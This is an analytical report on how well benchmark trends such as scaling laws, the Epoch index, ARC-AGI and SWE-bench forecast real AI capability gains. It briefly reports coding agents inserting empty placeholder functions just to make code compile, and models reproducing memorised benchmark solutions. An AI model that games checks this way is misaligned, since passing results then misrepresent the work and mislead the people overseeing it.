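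Hindsight could also have influenced the method, since Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because that number worked best in most of their experiments. To guard against this, they registered their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any Llama 2 model. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. Those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, though still better than predictions from compute. The test covered models released up to 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it missed the shift to reasoning models, which would have been the hardest test of the method.

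### Forecasts for early 2026

An observational scaling law gives little warning by itself, because someone has to run a model on the easy benchmarks before the formula can predict its score on the hard one. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) addressed this by first predicting how able the best model would be at a given time, then converting that ability into a score on the target benchmark.

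Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of this approach on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each version used either training compute or release date to predict benchmark scores. Some predicted the scores directly, while others first predicted an intermediate measure, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating. Elo ratings here measure how often people prefer a model's answer to another model's on the public website Chatbot Arena. They fitted each version to older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

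| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

This is close to the test economists use to judge whether a leading indicator adds value. A forecast from dates alone was wrong by 12.5 points, and the first component cut that error by about a third, to 8.2 points. A related comparison used each model's measured ability instead of predicting it. In that comparison, the error was 0.068 for the first component and 0.102 for compute. However, few models are ever the best of their time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

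Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless made such forecasts in February 2025 for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software; Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, and they used Elo because nearly every leading model had a rating. Low elicitation means using the same simple set of tools for every model, and high elicitation means using the best publicly known set-up.

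| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the high-elicitation forecast. The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been 62.2% when Pimpale and colleagues wrote, so they expected a gain of about 25 points, and the actual gain was about 19. They had instead warned that their method might be too cautious because it ignored reasoning models.

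The forecast for RE-Bench was much harder to get wrong, because its interval of almost eight years is compatible with nearly any view of AI progress. The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differed by 33 points because of the assumed difference in elicitation, which is more than the best score gained in a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs an almost complete table, but developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem with a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

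score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

This is the earlier logistic curve with the slope added. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so scores climb from near zero to near the maximum over a small range of capability. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if enough other models have scores that connect their benchmarks.

For the original version, Epoch AI used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. It then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Epoch therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

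On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table applies the formula to WinoGrande and to an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score, WinoGrande | Predicted score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |

The predicted score for o1 on the harder benchmark is 0.34, since 3 × (2.28 − 2.5) = −0.66 and 1 / (1 + e^0.66) = 0.34. The same difference in capability puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 ten points apart on WinoGrande and 55 points apart on the harder test. The fit is only approximate, as Ruan and colleagues' table lists GPT-4 at 87.5% on WinoGrande, about four points above the prediction.

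Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so one unit of the original scale is about 24 points. The absolute numbers mean nothing by themselves, but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points when the index was launched roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests. In November 2026 Epoch switched the calculation to a Bayesian model, which, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, naturally includes the uncertainty of the estimates.

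The index lengthens the useful life of benchmarks, but it does not remove the floor effect. If all models score close to zero on a new test, their scores give only a rough idea of its difficulty. Epoch thinks its difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The index is therefore least precise about the abilities that models do not yet have, which matter most for early warning.

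### Detecting a change of pace

A longer record lets researchers test whether progress is speeding up. Epoch has suggested the index could be an "early warning signal of rapid capabilities accelerations", for example if AI systems begin to automate AI research. To test this, Epoch simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast, while new benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. It calculated the scores these models would get, added noise, and estimated the index from the scores alone. It then fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' index scores over time and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

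Detection took two to three months with moderate noise, and about four times as long when the noise was eight times as high. It was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is realistic because a new method often starts at one company.

Epoch AI also ran the simulation with no acceleration, and the method still reported one 38% of the time on average (range 14% to 54%). If a real doubling occurred in 10 of 100 periods and the method detected every one, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so only 10 of its 44 alarms (23%) would be real. Epoch therefore recommends using the method, together with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations that deserve investigation.

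When Epoch applied the same procedure to real models, it found a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the largest acceleration on record would have narrowly missed it.

A separate Epoch AI analysis of data from December 2021 to December 2025 put the break on 8 April 2024. It estimated that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Seventeen record-setting models determine the fit. When Epoch repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times (90% interval). Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on how strongly the comparison penalised the extra line. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Epoch did not compare the two lines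 with a smooth exponential curve, which would speed up without any break.

The estimated break is in April 2024, five months before the o1 preview in September. Nobody could have located it in April, so it did not provide five months of warning. From April until the o1 preview, three models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) raised the record by a total of about 6 points, and the uncertainty interval of each model's score was wider than that. The method may also place the break too early because it requires the two fitted lines to meet. If capability jumps on one day and then grows faster, the lines can only approximate the jump by bending before it.

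Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of such a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions for the following six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the index, METR's task lengths and a combination of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

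The index was late as a warning. The scores that OpenAI published with o1 already showed large gains, and Epoch published its results more than a year after that release. An analyst who had the index when o1 came out, and a method as fast as the one in the simulation, might have confirmed a lasting change of pace around the end of that year. The index did add evidence that the gains were more than a single jump and extended over many tests.

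The delay may be shorter for people with access to unreleased models. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 that, according to the organisation Globaia, estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. The assessment used Anthropic's own version of the index for its benchmark trend. METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published with a recent model, mainly because METR included newer models that the public could not yet use.

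### Whether one number is enough

A single index makes sense only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, and they are. Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, and every pair correlated positively. The analysis used the 96 of 421 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The main factor, an underlying quantity that would raise all the scores together, accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

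Epoch AI suggests two explanations for this pattern. There may be a general ability that improves performance on everything, as some psychologists believe of human intelligence. Alternatively, companies may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure every new model improves in all of them. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a domain that no company has worked on, since a general ability should improve performance there too, while separate efforts would not.

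The evidence on acceleration somewhat supports the second explanation. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI found steady progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. However, that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

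Models also differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data, which Epoch AI cites, found a second component called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A single number fits even less well when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Epoch now maintains a separate index for hacking tests.

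The common factor may also mostly measure the size of the models rather than their ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that both ordinary factor analysis and observational scaling laws largely recover model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model with an additional layer, in which size influences several abilities, as in a scaling law, and these abilities influence benchmark scores. It also allows for measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to a large public leaderboard, the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than an observational scaling law did.

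Even among models of the same size, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with no fall or with one of more than 30 points. Part of the date effect is real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods.

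Zhu then tested how well the scores predict results on four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional assignments or tasks at a computer's command line. Each test hid one of the four and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. The table shows the average share of variation that each kind of predictor explained on models outside the fitted data.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
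|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The average improves forecasts a great deal over the date alone, and the three factors improve them a little more. This small further improvement is statistically clear under the linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the improvement is not specific to economic work. One number is a good summary for most purposes, but the information it loses matters when forecasting a particular domain.

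### From other benchmarks to the world

All the successful forecasts so far predict test scores from other test scores. Even when Zhu hid the economic benchmark, three similar ones remained among the predictors. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and a computer can usually score them. Much real work lacks these features, so a company that trains its models on such tasks can raise many scores together without a comparable gain in that work.

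High correlations along a chain do not solve the problem. Suppose that an index has a correlation of 0.9 with a coding benchmark, and that the benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with how much useful software people produce with the same models. The correlation *r* between the index and useful software must then lie within these limits:

0.9 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.54 ± 0.35

It could therefore be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Someone has to measure the second link directly, because a more accurate prediction of the coding benchmark cannot replace that measurement.

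The closest thing to an outside check is a comparison with METR's tests of how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI fitted a line between its combined capability score and the logarithm of task length on about 60% of the models. On the rest, the line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data, so combining benchmarks helped. But METR's measure is also based on automatically scored test tasks, mostly in software. It is more informative than an arbitrary index value, though still not a direct measure of real-world results.

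To forecast a real event, forecasters also need to know the score at which it becomes possible. They could correctly predict that the best model will reach 160 points next year and still not know whether that is enough to prove a famous conjecture or break into a company's network. They can estimate this threshold only after a few such events have happened, or from an argument about what the event requires. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, predicted when models would repair 90% of the faulty programs in a test, but not what would then change in the software industry.

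Epoch hopes researchers can eventually connect the index to an economic quantity, and has suggested that an extra point at the frontier might translate into revenue. Because the index and revenue have both risen over time, researchers could test this by comparing models released at about the same time to see whether those with higher scores earn more, after allowing for differences in price, marketing and existing customers.

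## ARC-AGI and common-sense tests

Some researchers have tried to measure general ability more directly than a combined index does by pooling many specific tests. They use tasks that most people can do without special training. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles, and common-sense tests consist of questions about everyday situations. Language models failed nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles for years and then suddenly solved most of them. They did well on the everyday questions much earlier.

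### A puzzle and its purpose

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed green outline with yellow and leave outlines with a gap unchanged. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

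Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Testing this requires tasks that the system has not practised, so each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule. Solvers need only basic ideas, such as that objects hold together and shapes can be symmetrical. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scoring private.

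### Five years of low scores

The first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying out combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 solved none that year, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. A straight line through those two scores would have reached 20% in 2036.

The contest winner's 20% does not count as a signal, because the program was not a frontier model and could only solve these puzzles. Specialised systems need little general ability to solve them. In 2025 ARC Prize gave an award to a network that solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with only about 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. A high score is therefore evidence of general ability only if the developer did not build the system for the test.

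Chollet took the low scores of language models as evidence that they entirely lacked the ability to put together a new program for an unfamiliar task. In his account, a model stores a vast number of small programs during pretraining and retrieves whichever one fits the prompt, but cannot combine them, so larger models of the same kind would not help. His view has held up fairly well, since base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But the flat scores were a poor measure of general AI progress, because models improved greatly at programming and exam questions between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. The scores also did not indicate how soon developers would supply the missing ability.

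### The leap of December 2024

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ended the flat stretch in scores on 20 December 2024. It solved 75.7% of 100 puzzles the public had not seen, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet, who wrote the analysis, called the result surprising. All-or-nothing scoring may have made the improvement look more abrupt than it was.

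The cheaper runs cost about $27 per puzzle and the expensive ones $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5. The o3 costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave a lower figure for the cheaper setting, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The size of the leap therefore partly reflects that training and the amount spent on each puzzle.

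The jump in scores came with reasoning models, so it gave no advance notice of them. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 three months earlier, and o1 already scored much higher on the puzzles than GPT-4o. ARC Prize had also found that o1's accuracy rose with the computing power it used per answer. The December result did give the public about four months' notice of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, though the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

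Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize (2025), reads the record more favourably, writing in its review of 2025 that ARC-AGI had "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning systems. This is fair in that few tests separated the new models from the old ones so clearly. The 2026 paper goes further, calling ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time to identify the change precisely. That is harder to accept, since o1's launch scores on other tests had already jumped, and Epoch AI's combined index later showed an acceleration in the same year.

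The paper also credits the first two versions of ARC-AGI with signalling the advances behind coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The leap did come before those tools were widely used, but in his December 2024 analysis Chollet predicted only that such abilities would soon become much cheaper and compete with human work. He did not mention coding agents there, so the link to them depends on hindsight.

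### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize announced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format, but solvers must combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People need about five minutes per puzzle. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on it. By 5 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that the reference site Longterm Wiki reproduces. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly refine its answers reached 54% at $30 per puzzle.

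Whether 54% is above or below human level depends on which people it is compared with. Chollet had written that a smart person could score over 95%, and ARC Prize included only puzzles that people in its trials had solved. However, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from ARC Prize's data that the average participant solved at most 53%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In the annual contest, which allows only programs that run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

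Some of this progress may come from practice with the puzzle format. In ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data included plenty of ARC puzzles. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer really new. A rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the same rise would have been in 2020.

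### ARC-AGI-3 and the test set-up

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means the player completed every level at least as efficiently as they did.

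The table gives scores on games hidden from the public. The harness is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
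|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, its makers took AI scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability. This soon became hard to believe. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, while the best ARC-AGI-3 scores were still close to zero. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous" compared with what such models could do in mathematics.

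OpenAI was puzzled too, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and long histories were condensed. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted settings of this kind, provided that they were available to all users and not developed for the test.

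A more elaborate harness raised the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. The harness ran the harder games a second time and kept the better result, which inflates the figure but cannot explain a rise from 13% to 95%. On the official test, the model mainly lacked a way to keep track of what it had learned.

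The foundation had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation called the model a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities, but did not claim it was generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

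How much warning ARC-AGI-3 gave depends on which event it is compared with. Scores passed 20% on 24 July, about two months after the Erdős result but nearly four months before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the November proof as drawing on the same abilities as the benchmark's games, including planning and memory. If so, the Erdős result should count too, and the benchmark gave no warning of it.

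### Everyday questions

WinoGrande and HellaSwag, both from 2019, are two of the best-known tests of common sense. A WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two possible words or names to fill it. In an invented example, "Anna lent Maria an umbrella because _ had left hers at home", the answer is Maria. If the sentence ends with "had brought two" instead, the answer is Anna. HellaSwag describes an everyday scene, such as a man taking the inner tube out of a bicycle wheel, and offers four continuations. The model should choose the one in which he looks for the hole, not the one in which he rides away.

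GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in March 2023, according to OpenAI's technical report. Guessing would score 25%, so GPT-4 had covered 94% of the range between chance and a perfect score, and the test was saturated by then. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, which is only 75% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Scores like these improved predictions for only a few of the eight outcome tasks that Gevers and Daelemans tried. Their other two benchmarks were Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA, which asks how to use objects. The revised versions of HellaSwag and Social IQA leave out weak questions, which cut HellaSwag from about 10,000 questions to 1,500. The revised versions of the other two benchmarks have reworded questions.

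The tasks covered emotions, sarcasm, false beliefs, hints, unstated assumptions, indirect requests, the timing of events in a dialogue, and the physical plausibility of short stories. The unrelated tests, which stood in for general ability, covered grammar, science, and mathematics and logic. The table shows the two clearest improvements in predicting a new model family, measured by R², the share of variation explained. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value is worse.

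| Task | Model size and unrelated tests | With common-sense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Plausible stories | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Predictions for unstated assumptions also improved, but less. Predictions for hints and indirect requests were useful under only one of two scoring measures, and those for emotions and sarcasm were still worse than guessing the average. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the two best-predicted tasks may be the most similar to the benchmarks, since both require choosing the option that fits a described situation.

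A stricter analysis, which controlled for model size, model family and the unrelated tests, found no clear link between any benchmark and any task, although with only 23 models it could easily have missed a real one. The benchmarks were also poor guides for choosing a model. A benchmark's top three models typically included no more than one of a task's top three, and models' ranks differed by about six places between the two.

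The revised benchmarks were no better predictors, and three of the four ranked the models much as the originals did. The reworded WinoGrande changed the ranking, but its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. The subject of a benchmark also mattered little, and overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks in their own area than with tasks in other areas.

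These results may not apply to frontier models, because the 23 models were openly available ones from 2022 to 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Some tasks had very few questions (31 for emotions), and the outcomes were themselves multiple-choice tests.

### The dates

The signal from ARC-AGI-1 came at the same time as the arrival of reasoning models, and the signal from ARC-AGI-2 came after it. The signal from ARC-AGI-3 came after AI first solved a famous mathematical problem. The common-sense tests were noisy measures of how well models understand conversation, an outcome with no specific date.

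| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | September to December 2024 | Between December 2024 and July 2026 | Preview of o1, September 2024 | 0 to −3 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By December 2025 | By July 2026 | Preview of o1, September 2024 | −6 to −15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 with adapter; not yet in standard harness | Disproof of Erdős's conjecture, May 2026 | −2 months |
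| HellaSwag | 2019 | By March 2023 | By March 2023 | None | Undefined |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | By March 2023 | After March 2023, if at all | None | Undefined |

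## SWE-bench and coding agents

ARC-AGI puzzles and everyday questions have little in common with paid work, so higher scores on them don't correspond to any obvious practical change. Programming tests are closer to a real job. In the best known, SWE-bench, a model has to fix existing software. Scores on it began to climb about a year before programmers routinely used coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs on their own.

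### From short functions to whole repositories

OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021 with a model called Codex. The test has 164 problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. For example, a problem might ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. Automatic checks then run the function on sample inputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, so it had already passed the 20% mark when the test was released. GPT-4o passed 90% in May 2024.

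Professional programmers seldom get such self-contained problems. They spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, which academic researchers published in October 2023, uses records of such changes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a user's report of a fault or request for a feature) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's whole code repository as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

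OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores a model's patch with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and is used to detect patches that break other parts of the code. The model sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes.

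One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login code searched the database for a user even when it received no username. The human fix makes the code stop immediately if the username or password is missing. The change is tiny, but the model has to find the right place for it among thousands of files.

### From 2% to 95%

The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks. Some tasks were faulty because their tests rejected correct fixes or their issues left out necessary information. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) therefore presented a cleaned subset. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

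When the subset was released, GPT-4o solved 33% of it with the best openly available tools. With the same tools, it had solved only 16% of the original set, so the cleaning alone raised its score above 20%.

| Date | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 2% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33% |
| December 2024 | o3 | Verified | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9% |
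| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 95.0% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, since developers mostly test their own models with their own tools. The 95% comes from a leaderboard on which 99 of the 100 entries were self-reported, according to Digital Applied (2026). Digital Applied also found that the same model's scores varied by 5.2 points across three agent programs.

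### Why OpenAI gave up on the test

Progress slowed in late 2025, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It examined 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required details the issue didn't mention. In one task, for example, the tests load a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

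That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%. If the 82 were impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%. Fable 5 reportedly scored 95%, which means it failed only 25 tasks and passed at least 57 of the 82.

The benchmark's projects are public, so their later code is in the models' training data. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, each could reproduce some of the human patches or the exact wording of some issues. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This exposure may explain how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting that the issue doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in a later version.

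OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

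A model can score 80% on a test with 30% broken tasks because some of those tasks are too easy, with checks so limited that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, which led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark before OpenAI did.

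### Two events to measure against

Wide professional use of coding agents came gradually, so any date for it is a judgement. Anthropic made its agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, and announced that by November its revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. November 2025 is a reasonable date for wide use, since few companies would spend that much on a tool they didn't find useful.

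The rewriting of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, has a more exact date. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. The work took 11 days and ended on 14 May 2026, when Sumner, Bun's creator, merged the new code into the project. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

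Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. When told to make the code compile, the agents sometimes replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the instructions. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks, but it introduced 19 faults that were discovered later and have since been fixed.

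Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Fable 5. However, the new version of Bun is public and in use. Willison (2026) found it in an installed copy of Claude Code. Translation is also unusually well suited to AI, because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do and the tests can check it. In this respect it is more like SWE-bench than like designing something new.

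The best SWE-bench score passed 20% in August 2024. That was 15 months before coding agents came into wide use, if we date wide use to November 2025, and 21 months before the Bun rewrite. If wide use began with the general release of Claude Code instead, the first lead shrinks to 9 months. The best score had passed 50% by December 2024, 11 months before November 2025 and 17 months before the Bun rewrite. SWE-bench scores rose first on any reasonable choice of dates.

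HumanEval scores also rose before the change in capability, but more than four years before, which is too early to help much in predicting its timing. HumanEval's tasks resemble the work of autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. GitHub released a preview of one, Copilot, in June 2021, a month before HumanEval came out.

### Patches that pass but would not be merged

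METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether a score of 60% in 2025 meant that AI could already handle 60% of a project's issues. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

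Because maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower than the automatic ones on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which a second attempt might fix. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. Newer models made fewer serious mistakes. The gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

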